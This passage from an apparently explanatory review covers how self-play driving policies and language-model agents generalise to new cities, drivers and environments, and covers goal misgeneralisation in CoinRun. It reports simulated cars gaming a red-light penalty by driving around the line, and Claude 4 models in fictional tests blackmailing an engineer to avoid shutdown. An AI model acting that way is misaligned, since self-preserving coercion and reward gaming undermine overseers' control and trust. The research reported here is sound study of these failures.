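where the simulator draws C between 0 and 1 for each vehicle. Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second can reach its next waypoint only by squeezing through a gap, with a 25% chance of a collision. The expected reward for the waypoint is 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19, and the expected penalty is 0.25 × 2C, or 0.5C. Taking the gap therefore pays only if C is below 0.375. A driver with a C of 0.1 should learn to take the gap, and one with a C of 0.9 should learn to wait. If C is at least 0.5, a collision also ends that vehicle's drive, so careful drivers lose their later rewards as well.

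The policy receives its own reward weights as an input, so a single network can learn many driving styles. It doesn't observe the other drivers' weights and has to infer how careful they are from their movements. After training, the developer chooses the weights for the finished car. Sisask and colleagues set every penalty to its maximum in their tests.

Sisask and colleagues checked whether the random weights produced varied behaviour near the end of training. Pairs in which both vehicles had a weight C below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions. At least one vehicle with a C that low was involved in 49% of collisions, although only about 19% of random pairs would include one. The simulator therefore contained reckless drivers. The weight for leaving the road had less effect, because drivers avoided the edge equally well at any value above 0.25.

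The simulator in *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) takes maps from recordings of real traffic and adds parked cars, clusters of crashed vehicles and construction zones, as well as jaywalking pedestrians and vehicles that follow simple, hand-written rules. It also hides the goal from 30% of the vehicles that the policy controls, so the policy has to learn to drive sensibly without knowing its destination.

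### Gigaflow's results

Many of these ideas come from Gigaflow, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues presented in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gigaflow trained for ten days and covered 1.6 billion km of simulated driving. It learned without recordings of human drivers. Its few maps were all geometric variations on synthetic roads from CARLA, a widely used driving simulator.

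Gigaflow scored 93, 99 and 92 out of 100 on three sets of routes in the CARLA simulator. Those tests used the same family of maps as its training, so its results on real road layouts are better evidence of generalisation. nuPlan is a collection of drives recorded in four cities, and Gigaflow scored 93.8 out of 100 on Val14, a set of 1,118 nuPlan scenes. On a benchmark built from Waymo's recordings, it scored 99.2% on a combined measure that its developers designed.

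In a long self-play test, Gigaflow's cars averaged more than 3 million km between incidents (collisions or departures from the road). Cornelisse and colleagues cite human rates of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km in the United States and one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco. These figures don't establish that Gigaflow is safer than a person, because the simulated cars drove among copies of themselves, on a different mix of roads, and were given the exact positions of other vehicles instead of having to recognise them.

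### An attempt to reproduce it in Tartu

In August 2026, Sisask and colleagues reported their attempt to build a similar system. They trained two small policies, each for 8 to 10 days on a single graphics processor. One was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and the other was a simpler network with a recurrent memory. Both had about 600,000 parameters, compared with roughly 6 million for Gigaflow. These are their driving scores in CARLA, out of 100:

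| CARLA routes | Simpler network | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| LAV | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| Longest6 | 18 | 23 | 92 |

The driving score combines how much of the route a car completes with a reduction for infractions. On the Leaderboard routes, the transformer completed 84% of the distance on average, compared with 97% for Gigaflow. Most of the transformer's shortfall in driving score came from infractions, and with Gigaflow's much smaller reduction it would have scored roughly 80.

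Many of the infractions reflect differences between the training and test rules. The researchers reviewed 110 red-light violations by the transformer and estimate that 84% happened when the light changed after the car had crossed the stop line. CARLA penalises a car that hasn't fully entered the junction when the light changes, but the training simulator doesn't. The policies also had no incentive to stop at stop signs, because the map of Tartu doesn't distinguish them from the much more common yield signs and the researchers treated them all as yield signs. In 62% of 117 stop-sign violations, the car had nobody to give way to, but in another 14% it failed to yield and created a danger.

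In the other 16% of red-light violations, cars exploited a flaw in the simulator. The simulator represents a red light as a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction, and penalises a car for touching the line. Some cars crossed into the oncoming lane and drove around it. More varied trips wouldn't discourage this, because cars can avoid the penalty in the same way at every junction with traffic lights. The researchers suggest also penalising cars for driving through the junction on red. They don't know why Gigaflow hardly ever ran red lights, since as far as they can tell it modelled them in much the same way.

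The transformer collided about as often as Gigaflow in CARLA, so the low driving scores exaggerate the difference in how well the two avoid other road users. The gap was also much smaller on Waymo's recorded scenes, where traffic lights and stop signs don't affect the score. The transformer scored 96.4% there and Gigaflow scored 99.2%.

The study also supports randomising the car's response. CARLA has more complicated vehicle physics than the training simulator. The policies steered too much or too little and made no meaningful progress in CARLA until the researchers varied the steering and acceleration by up to 10%. The researchers don't give scores for the policies without this variation, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

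Several differences could explain the rest of the gap to Gigaflow:

- **Network size.** Gigaflow's network has about ten times as many parameters.
- **Practice.** The transformer trained on 57 years of driving and the simpler network on 630, both far less than Gigaflow.
- **Maps.** Gigaflow trained on CARLA's maps, while the Tartu policies had never practised some of its tight turns and sometimes stopped halfway through them.
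- **Hidden physics.** Gigaflow's policy could observe how strongly its car steered and accelerated.
- **Rules.** The Tartu policies trained without any reward for stopping at stop signs.

The study doesn't isolate any of these. In preliminary experiments, larger networks made little difference. The transformer also matched the simpler network on the Leaderboard routes with less than a tenth as much driving. Neither result shows how well a larger network would drive with as much practice as Gigaflow had.

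Tests on the map of Tartu showed which traffic rules the transformer had learned. In 128 trips that began in the wrong lane for a turn, the car changed lanes in time in all but one. In 63 trips, two cars approached a junction or roundabout on a collision course, one on the main road and one on a side road. They never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases, although it had priority. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome of only one trip. The policy had evidently learned to determine which car goes first from the cars' movements alone. This works when the same policy drives both cars, but a human driver on the main road expects to go first.

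### Whether a policy needs the map of its city

Two studies from 2026 appear to disagree about whether a driving policy needs to train on the streets of the city where it will drive. Wu and colleagues found almost no benefit from doing so. They trained five policies, each on a different set of maps: Waymo's recordings, all four nuPlan cities, the three American nuPlan cities, Las Vegas alone, and five synthetic towns from CARLA. They then tested each policy, without further training, on Waymo's scenes and in each of the four nuPlan cities.

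The policies were scored on realism and safety, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Realism describes how closely the cars' speeds, distances and positions match those of recorded human drivers. Safety covers collisions, near-collisions, leaving the road and driving in the wrong direction. Average realism across the five test locations ranged only from 0.720 for the policy trained in synthetic towns to 0.731 for the one trained on Waymo's maps, and average safety ranged from 0.722 to 0.740. The policy trained in synthetic towns did almost as well as the others, even though the Waymo training set has about 487,000 scenes. In the earlier MetaDrive experiment, by contrast, training on more generated maps didn't help on Waymo's scenes.

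The policy trained in American cities also coped with driving on the left in Singapore. It had only practised driving on the right, but it scored 0.747 for realism there, compared with 0.748 for the policy whose training included Singapore. The map data probably explain much of this, because they contain the direction of each lane, and training rewards a car for following it. The car could treat Singapore as a new arrangement of familiar lanes, much as the racing drone treated a new track as a series of familiar gates, although turning right across oncoming traffic was new.

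Wu and colleagues attribute the transfer to their randomisation, but all five policies used the same randomisation, so the comparison doesn't test this explanation. The results are also less precise than they look, because each combination of policy and location had only about 100 scenarios. If each scenario scored 0 or 1, an average of 0.74 would have a standard error of about 0.04, so moderate differences between policies in any one city could easily go unnoticed. They work at Applied Intuition, a company that sells simulation software and so benefits from the conclusion that simulated variety is enough. They didn't test the policies on a real vehicle.

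Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, found a large benefit from practising on the new city's map. Their method, NOMAD, adapts an existing policy in four steps:

1. Train a policy to imitate human drivers in one city. For Boston, this used 3,200 recorded scenes of nine seconds each.
2. Obtain a map of the new city, along with rough figures for its speed limits and traffic density.
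3. Generate new scenes by placing cars and goals at random on that map. For Singapore, this gave 25,600 scenes.
4. Improve the policy by self-play in those scenes. It earns 1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. A further penalty discourages it from straying too far from the original, humanlike policy.

A trip succeeds if the car gets within 2 metres of its goal in nine seconds. The Boston policy succeeded in 42% of Singapore scenarios before adaptation. After self-play, the best versions succeeded in 87% to 94%, depending on how much realism they gave up for success. The share of trips that failed with the car leaving the road fell from 36% to 0.9%.

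Most of this improvement doesn't come from undoing the damage of the move, as these success rates show:

| Policy | Tested in | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation in Boston | Boston | 55.8% |
| Imitation in Boston | Singapore | 42.3% |
| Imitation in Boston | Singapore, with the map mirrored | 44.0% |
| Imitation in Singapore | Singapore | 55.5% |
| Imitation in Boston, then practice on Singapore's map | Singapore | 87.3% to 94.3% |

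The Boston policy failed in nearly half its trips even in Boston, so moving it to Singapore raised its failure rate by only about 13 percentage points. Mirroring the map, which puts traffic back on the right, recovered less than 2 of those points. Much of the benefit of practice on Singapore's map therefore came from correcting general weaknesses in a policy that had learned from only 3,200 short recordings.

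To test whether the practice had to take place in Singapore, Wang and colleagues trained the Boston policy further through self-play in Boston. It then did better in Singapore, but its success levelled off well below NOMAD's. This is their best evidence that the local map matters. However, practice in Boston started from recorded scenes, while practice in Singapore used generated ones, eight for each piece of map, so some of the difference could come from having more scenes to practise on.

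The test was also easier in one respect than driving in an unfamiliar city, because all of nuPlan's Singapore recordings come from a single district and the training and test scenes share a road network. The traffic was new to NOMAD's cars, but they could already have practised on the same streets. This setup is realistic for a company that has the map of its delivery area, but it doesn't show how the adapted policy would drive elsewhere in Singapore.

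The two studies differ in too many ways to contradict each other directly:

| | TerraZero | NOMAD |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Untrained network | Imitation of human drivers in one city |
| What varies in self-play | Starts, goals, density, scripted road users, signals, vehicle sizes and response, reward weights | Starts, goals and traffic density |
| What the tests measure | Realism and safety | Success and realism |

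The difference in measures matters most. TerraZero's safety score doesn't include reaching a goal, so a car that creeps along can score well. Policies with similar realism scores can also have very different success rates. In NOMAD's Singapore results, the policy trained by imitation in Singapore succeeded 13 percentage points more often than the one from Boston, but its realism score was only 0.02 higher. TerraZero's policies, whose realism scores span 0.011, could therefore differ by several percentage points in how often they reach their goals.

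The studies show that a policy trained on other cities' maps with plenty of randomisation can keep its realism and safety in a new city, and that practice on the new map can greatly improve a weak imitation policy. They leave open whether a policy trained as broadly as TerraZero's would reach more goals after practising locally. To find out, researchers would need to train a policy in Boston with full randomisation and measure its success in Singapore with and without local practice. Until then, it makes sense for a delivery company to include its own city's map in training, since both systems need a detailed lane map to drive and the company will have one anyway.

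### Unfamiliar drivers

When a policy leaves its simulator, it meets new streets and drivers that are no longer copies of itself. In May 2026, Distelzweig and colleagues introduced BehaviorBench, a set of tests that puts the same planner (the policy that drives the tested car) into several kinds of traffic. A planner scores 0 on a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or doesn't reach its goal. Otherwise it can score up to 100 for driving comfortably and keeping to its lane.

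The researchers trained a planner by self-play with a simple, fixed reward. They compared it with PDM, a rule-based planner that follows its lane, considers 15 possible ways to continue and picks the best one that avoids a collision. These are the scores on 1,000 difficult scenes from Waymo's recordings, such as merges, blocked lanes and dense traffic:

| Other traffic | Self-play planner | Rule-based planner |
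|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play planner | 59.5 | 29.1 |
| Aggressive drivers | 58.4 | 34.0 |
| Normal drivers | 54.1 | 29.6 |
| A mixture of aggressive, normal and cautious drivers | 51.5 | 24.6 |
| A model that imitates human drivers | 48.5 | 30.4 |
| Drivers that follow simple rules | 46.7 | 24.0 |
| Cautious drivers | 44.3 | 16.5 |
| Replayed human drivers, who don't react | 38.8 | 20.6 |

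The self-play planner did best when driving among copies of itself. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that it overfits to the drivers it trained with. The table alone doesn't establish this, because some kinds of traffic are harder for any planner. Between the first row and the last, the self-play planner's score falls by 35%, but the score of the rule-based planner, which hadn't trained with any of these drivers, falls by 29%. The self-play planner still beats the rule-based one in every row.

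Collisions during training are stronger evidence. The self-play planner almost never caused a collision when driving among copies of itself, but it caused them about ten times as often among drivers that followed simple rules. Its collision rate among the rule-following drivers did not improve steadily over 100 billion training steps. The difference between the two rates was even larger with a more detailed reward that also covered comfort and lane-keeping.

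This planner trained without randomised reward weights, so the result isn't evidence against Gigaflow's method. Distelzweig and colleagues describe randomised weights as an effective remedy, though one that takes a lot of compute at Gigaflow's scale. They used such weights to create the aggressive, normal and cautious drivers in their tests, but they didn't train a planner with them and compare it with the fixed-reward planner across all the test traffic. That comparison would directly measure how much varied drivers help.

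They also found that the standard benchmark, Val14, is a poor test of how well a planner handles other drivers. The rule-based planner scores 92.1 out of 100. Gigaflow scores 93.8 and TerraZero 94.2, but a planner can earn most of those points by following its lane and checking for collisions. The self-play planner from BehaviorBench scored only 67.2, largely because it drove uncomfortably and too close to other vehicles.

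A harder benchmark, InterPlan, adds construction zones, accidents, jaywalkers and difficult lane changes to nuPlan's scenes. On its 80 official scenes, the rule-based planner scores about 42 and TerraZero's policy scores 70.9. TerraZero's training included most of these hazards, so the result shows that the policy can handle familiar kinds of hazard in new scenes, but it is weaker evidence about hazards absent from the simulator.

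In both benchmarks, the other vehicles follow a simple rule for keeping their distance from the car ahead, which may hide the benefits of self-play. *DriveZero* (2026), a report from the carmaker Xiaomi, describes a policy that learned by driving one car among replayed and rule-based traffic. The policy scored 94.3 on Val14, about the same as TerraZero. Letting it drive some of the other cars during training as well brought only a small benefit on nuPlan. The Xiaomi team attributes this to the benchmark's rule-based traffic, which doesn't reward more natural interaction. They still use the self-play version for real-world deployment, because they expect rule-based and replayed cars to respond less like real drivers than cars driven by the policy. If their explanation is right, a developer can't use nuPlan scores to decide whether self-play is worthwhile.

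*SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play policies may behave unpredictably around human drivers and fail to coordinate with them safely. Its method keeps the policy close to a model trained on recordings of people. TerraZero, which uses randomised training without such recordings, scored 0.740 for the realism of its vehicles, compared with 0.741 for SPACeR and 0.710 for ordinary self-play. For pedestrians and cyclists, however, TerraZero scored 0.688 and SPACeR 0.729. Randomisation therefore seems to replace recordings of human behaviour less well for pedestrians and cyclists than for vehicles.

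### From exact positions to camera images

In the driving simulators described so far, the policy receives exact positions. A real car has to estimate positions from its sensors, and some objects are hidden from them. Sisask and colleagues say their policies will have to train with hidden objects and detection errors before they can work in practice. Training directly on images is slow, so several projects in 2026 first taught a policy to drive with exact positions, then used it to teach a second policy that works from images.

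Xiaomi's camera policy learns from recorded scenes. For each scene, the first policy uses the exact positions to compute the path it would drive, and the camera policy learns to produce the same path from the images. The researchers can also give the first policy a different destination, so one recording can provide several training examples. On a benchmark that scores planned paths in recorded scenes, the camera policy scored 94.8 out of 100, the same as the human drivers. After training on additional simulated scenes, it scored 95.3. However, the surrounding traffic in such scenes doesn't respond as it would on a street.

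*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) takes a similar approach but lets the camera policy drive in simulation while the first policy corrects it. The camera policy therefore learns from its own mistakes, as the estimator in Rapid Motor Adaptation did. The developers then adapt its vision to real images. On a harder benchmark with scenes altered to simulate deviations from the recorded path, this system scored 50.1. Xiaomi's scored 51.5, which rose to 57.1 with the additional simulated scenes. In this case, more varied training helped in the altered scenes but slightly lowered the score in the original ones. *SHRED* (2026) describes *TerraTransfer*, which instead connects a self-play policy to a vision network that other developers have already trained.

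These studies represent real roads mainly through maps, recorded traffic and recorded images. Every score here comes from a simulator or recorded scenes, and none measures how often a car crashes on a public road. Sisask and colleagues consider their collision rates too high for real traffic, and Wu and colleagues leave tests on physical vehicles to future work. Xiaomi chose self-play for real-world deployment, but its main benchmark scores come from a policy trained without self-play.

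## Training language-model agents on many environments

Unlike most of the policies described so far, an agent built on a large language model starts with a network already trained on a vast amount of text. It can often make some progress in an online shop or a puzzle game before practising there, and reinforcement learning then adjusts this initial policy. Since 2025, several teams have tested whether practising in more kinds of environment makes these agents better in new ones.

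### What an environment contains

*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines a language-model agent's environment by the actions it permits, such as writing a reply or calling a tool, and the observations and rewards it returns. An observation might be a web page or the output of a program.

In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) generate whole apps for agents to practise in. A shopping app, for example, has a database of products, customers, carts and orders. Its tools are short programs that read or change the database, such as by searching the products or placing an order. If the task is to buy a red mug, the starting database must include a red mug and the customer's account details. After the agent finishes, a checker compares the database with its starting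 state to determine whether the agent completed the task.

Language models write all of this code, so some tasks are impossible and some checkers are wrong. To catch these, a separate program with full access to the database tries to solve each task. The researchers keep a task only if its checker rejects the database before the program runs and accepts it afterwards.

### More tasks or more environments

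If a customer asks a shopping agent for a blue mug instead of a red one, the agent has a new task in the same environment. If the shop starts requiring a manager's approval for every order, or its search tool returns product codes instead of descriptions, the agent has a new environment. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) make roughly this distinction in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*. Tasks differ in their goals, constraints and starting conditions, while environments differ in the rules that determine which actions are available, what they do, what the agent observes and what feedback it gets. Two programs with different code still count as the same environment if the agent can't tell them apart by acting in them.

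The paper reports no experiments of its own. It argues that agents need practice under many sets of rules to cope with new ones, and that more tasks under fixed rules can't replace this. Zhang and colleagues largely accept that more tasks may be enough for an agent that will always work with the same tools. They also accept that careful human design is often the fastest way to get good environments. Their position is therefore compatible with a company spending its whole budget on refund tasks if its agent will only ever handle refunds in the company's own system.

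### Adding environments without adding practice

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) directly tested the effect of training on more environments. They wrote 400 small environments, each of which generates problems of one type, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku, and checks the answers. These are much simpler than a shop because the episode ends after the model gives one answer. The researchers kept 50 environments out of training, with 50 problems from each, much as some of Procgen's levels were kept out. They trained four language models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the other environments, using the same settings each time.

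For all four models, accuracy on the held-out environments was higher with larger sets of training environments. Models trained on a single environment did not lack data, because it could generate unlimited problems. But that environment was multiplication, and a different one might have led to higher or lower accuracy. A larger set is also more likely to include an environment similar to one in the test set. For example, the 256 training environments include SkyscraperSumPuzzle, and the 50 held-out environments include SkyscraperPuzzle.

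Zeng and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving on its original training problems and trained it on all 400 environments for about 1,100 GPU hours. Its average score on six reasoning benchmarks rose by 3.37 percentage points, while 3,600 more hours on the original problems added only 0.49. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because the new training also made problems harder whenever the model got 90% right at its current highest level. Adjusting difficulty this way helped by itself in a separate test with 256 environments, where a fixed range of difficulties did worse even though it covered every level the models had reached.

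Szot and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison for agents that use tools. They generated 64 apps with 458,752 tasks and trained 849 models on different selections. Reinforcement learning for every selection would have taken too much compute, so they trained the models to copy successful runs of a stronger model.

A fixed number of tasks can be spread over many apps or few. For example, 4,096 tasks could be 512 in each of 8 apps or 64 in each of 64 apps. With a total of 64 to 512 tasks, models trained on 8 apps did best in unfamiliar apps. With 4,096 or more, models trained on 64 apps clearly did best. Szot and colleagues suggest that a small set of tasks is more useful for training when it covers only a few tools. Similarly, writing new instructions worked better when there were few tasks, while repeating each instruction with several starting databases worked better when there were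 many.

They then compared two ways of choosing 32,768 tasks. One used 32 apps with 1,024 instructions each. The other used 64 apps with 128 instructions each and four databases per instruction. These are the success rates, in per cent, of a model with 9 billion parameters:

| Test | Before training | 32 apps | 64 apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, harder tasks | 26.4 | 53.0 | 56.2 |
| ASTRA-Bench | 71.8 | 74.2 | 75.5 |
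| BFCL, multi-turn | 39.3 | 47.5 | 49.9 |
| New apps from the same generator | 1.5 | 56.0 | 63.0 |

Models with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters also scored higher in all four tests when trained on the more varied selection, but the largest model's advantage on AppWorld was only 0.3 points. On ASTRA-Bench, training on either selection made the largest model slightly worse. The varied selection also had more irrelevant records in each database, so the table overstates how much the apps and databases contributed. The comparison of 8 and 64 apps doesn't have this problem.

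Other teams found that scores rise with the number of environments, though the gains usually shrink as more are added. In *Agent-World* (2026), the average score across four kinds of test rose from 18.4% with none of its environments to 38.5% with 1,978, and the gains shrank after the first 500. *ToolVerse* (2026) reports that going from 100 to 422 environments raised one benchmark score from 35.0% to 37.5% and another from 27.3% to 32.4%. Such comparisons can confuse the effect of variety with the effect of more training data. *EnvScaler* (2026), for example, selected environments from a single dataset, so runs with more environments probably also had more training examples.

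### When an environment teaches a bad habit

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, looked at which environments an agent trains in. They used reinforcement learning to train models in one of five environments and tested them in all five: an online shop (WebShop), questions to answer with a search engine (SearchQA), crafting items as in the game Minecraft (TextCraft), household chores described in text (ALFWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI). These are the scores, out of 100, of a model with 7 billion parameters:

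| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

On average, training in one environment raised the agent's score there by about 41 points and its score in the others by 3.4 points. But training in BabyAI cut the WebShop score by nearly two thirds. Xi and colleagues found that the agent had come to depend on an accidental cue, the list of available actions that BabyAI gives at every step.

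Training in a second environment didn't reliably improve performance in unseen ones. A model trained in TextCraft and then in BabyAI scored 23.0 in WebShop, compared with 38.3 after TextCraft alone. The order of training also mattered. Training in BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a TextCraft score almost 16 points higher than training in the reverse order. Xi and colleagues also trained a model in all five environments together. It performed strongly in each, but none of the five was left out to test generalisation.

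Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found that training in one environment usually lowered performance in others. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters in one of WebShop, ALFWorld, the simulated laboratory SciWorld or the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. When the model had first been given supervised training, all twelve scores in the other environments fell. That supervised training had included examples from three of the four environments, so the model's scores had further to fall than those of the models in Xi and colleagues' study.

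Their remedy resembles domain randomisation. In half of the training episodes, they added irrelevant text to the agent's observations, such as the colour of a wall, and left the task unchanged. After training in WebShop, this raised the score in ALFWorld from 17.0 to 25.8, in Sokoban from 9.0 to 11.8 and in SciWorld from 13.8 to 15.5. The Sokoban and SciWorld scores were still below those of the model before reinforcement learning, and the benefit was much smaller after training in ALFWorld or Sokoban. Each result is an average over three seeds, and the amount of training was the same with and without the extra text, so the comparison is fairly direct evidence that varying one property of an environment can help.

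Liu and colleagues also suggest that training on environments with longer observations and longer plans harms generalisation less, and that realism matters little, since training on the abstract Sokoban generalised better than training on the realistic ALFWorld. They call this evidence indicative rather than conclusive because they compared only four environments.

### New skills or existing ones

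The argument for varied training was first made about networks trained from scratch, which have to learn a general skill and may learn accidental cues instead. A language model may already have the general skill, and training may only make the model use it more often. Training on SearchQA raised the 7-billion-parameter model's WebShop score by 18.5 points. In Xi and colleagues' example, the untrained agent pasted the whole instruction into the shop's search box, while the trained one searched for the key details. A model of this size could probably write a short search query before training, so it may have mainly learned when to write one.

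Other results fit this explanation. *GEM* (2025) reports early signs that training only on easy Sudoku puzzles improves performance on other kinds of reasoning problems, and variety can't explain that gain. Zhu and colleagues were able to compress the changes that training made to a model, which would be surprising if training had added many new skills.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AutoEnv*, show how much agents rely on what words normally mean. They generated 36 text environments, some with reversed meanings, so that poison restores health and water reduces it. When they reversed the descriptions in ordinary environments but kept the rules the same, performance fell by 68.8%. Their main experiment measures how well one method of improving an agent, such as rewriting its instructions, works across many environments, but it doesn't test transfer to held-out environments. The best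 method gained about 8 points on six environments and 3 on all 36, but the two figures come from different language models.

Earlier training also affects what a held-out test measures. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning in Sokoban cut the WebShop score by 56% for a model without the supervised preparation, but by only 11% for one whose preparation had included WebShop examples. If a few examples can make that much difference, so can pretraining. WebShop, ALFWorld and Sokoban have been public for years, and outsiders can rarely check whether a model's pretraining data included descriptions of them or solutions to them.

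Newly generated environments reduce this risk. Szot and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter model solved only 1.5% of tasks in their held-out apps before training, so it can't have already learned the answers. However, those apps came from the same generator as the training apps, so they are a fairly weak test of generalisation. They also contain familiar things such as carts and orders, which appear in any language model's training text.

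Comparing models given equal practice on few or many environments partly separates the effect of the later training from that of pretraining, because both models had the same pretraining. Any difference between them comes from the later training, although more environments might simply draw out more of what the model already knew. Which explanation is right may not matter to a developer whose agent will work in ordinary shops and offices, but it matters for an agent that has to use unfamiliar equipment or obey unusual rules, where pretraining helps less.

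### Training an agent's conduct

Developers also want good conduct to carry over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where it did not. In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models, acting as autonomous agents, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent their own shutdown. The researchers attribute this largely to a gap in the training distribution. Most of the models' safety training consisted of ordinary chats, while the tests gave them tools and a goal to pursue.

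Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 invented dilemmas similar to those used to test it for misconduct, with responses that rejected the unethical option. Misconduct in the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that also reasoned about ethics reduced it to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1%. But training on cases like the tests did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of behaviour.

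Another dataset consisted of chats in which a user faces a dilemma and the model gives advice, without using tools or taking any action itself. Training on 3 million tokens of these chats worked as well on the original tests as training on 85 million tokens of the look-alike dilemmas. The resulting model also did best overall in the audits among the experimental models. The advice chats were all of one kind, so this isn't evidence for variety. The quality of the responses mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude revised each response to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misconduct rate was 19%.

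Kutasov and colleagues tested variety in a separate reinforcement learning experiment. They took chats in which a user makes a harmful request and added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to some of them, without changing the requests. The tools were never useful for the task. When training included these versions, the model's behaviour in the tests improved faster, an effect they call "small but significant". They conclude that safety training needs a diverse set of environments. But the tests also involved tools, so the additions made the training a little more like the tests as well as more varied, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

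## Judging whether a policy will work in an environment it has not seen

Varied training makes a policy more reliable under the kinds of variation included in the simulator, and sometimes under similar kinds, as when the robot trained with Rapid Motor Adaptation crossed mud and tall grass. When a new condition resembles nothing in training, a high score on held-out scenarios is a poor guide to what the policy will do. Policies can fail in such conditions for different reasons, and a test that exposes one problem can miss another.

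### When the goal always coincided with something else

In the standard levels of CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. An agent that has learned to reach the coin therefore earns the same reward as one that has learned only to run right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested which of these behaviours training produces. They trained agents on generated levels with the coin in its usual place, where reaching it gave 10 points and ended the episode. Then they moved the coin to a random reachable place.

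The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles on their way to the right-hand end, but they generally ignored the coin. The levels had been varied enough for the agents to learn to get through new ones, but not enough for them to learn to collect the coin. This is goal misgeneralisation, and the result was consistent across random seeds.

An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident. To find out how many, Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would touch a coin it couldn't see. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, reports a similar experiment with 100,000 training levels, in which the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Without the baseline, a tester could easily mistake 59% for a moderate ability to find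 coins.

Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin in a random place in some of the training levels. Moving it in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often agents ran past it in the test, and moving it in more levels reduced this further. The effect was large even though the reward changed little. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits about 55% of moved coins, it loses less than 1% of its training return when 2% of coins are moved.

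The coin doesn't have to appear everywhere during training either. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level could find coins anywhere in a level. But in a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, a mouse trained to find cheese that was always in the top right corner kept going there when they moved the cheese. Spreading the cheese over a larger region around the corner helped, but the mouse kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

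#### How rare the separating scenarios can be

The 2% from CoinRun isn't a general rule. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* describes three maze tasks in which some training levels separated the intended goal from a substitute, for example by placing cheese away from its usual corner. The share of these levels was varied from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. When training levels were sampled at random, policies in two of the tasks pursued the wrong goal until the share reached about 10%. In the third task, 1% was enough to prevent this.

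A theorem in the same paper shows why a small share of separating levels can fail. It assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that training stops at some policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. If the share of separating levels is at most ε, one of the policies that training might stop at pursues the substitute goal everywhere. For example, if training gets within 0.01 of the best average return and 0.5% of delivery addresses are on the left-hand side of the street, training can stop at a policy that always parks the car on the right. If half the addresses in the next city are on the left, and the car loses at least 0.8 on each of those trips, its average return there is at least 0.4 below the best possible. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and in CoinRun a small share was enough to prevent it.

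Selecting levels by regret is meant to give a stronger guarantee. The paper proves that if a policy can observe the whole level and its worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest possible, its return is within ε of the best possible under any distribution of the levels. In the experiments, the regret-based methods usually trained on separating levels far more often than the generator produced them. On the task with cheese in the corner, all of these methods learned the right goal when 1% of the generated levels were separating levels, while random sampling failed.

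The methods depend on good estimates of regret. ACCEL, which edits promising levels, worked at every share above zero when the researchers gave it the exact best return for each level. In practice nobody has that number, so they also estimated it from the highest return reached on the level during training. On a task with keys and chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than random sampling. High returns on the separating levels were hard to reach by chance, so the estimate probably undervalued those levels.

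#### Breaking the correlations on purpose

A developer can test whether a policy has learned the wrong goal by listing everything that accompanied the right goal in training, then building scenarios that separate each item from that goal. For the delivery car, the address may always have been on the right-hand side of the road, near a street lamp, or at the end of the planned route. Each of these needs its own scenario, because moving the address to the left doesn't show whether the car is driving towards street lamps.

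After moving the coin, Langosco and colleagues knew that their agent wasn't pursuing it, but not whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end or simply to the right. To find out, they made the wall permeable. The agent ran through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall, which suggests it was simply heading right. The network that predicted future reward during training had learned something different, and gave its highest values just in front of the wall.

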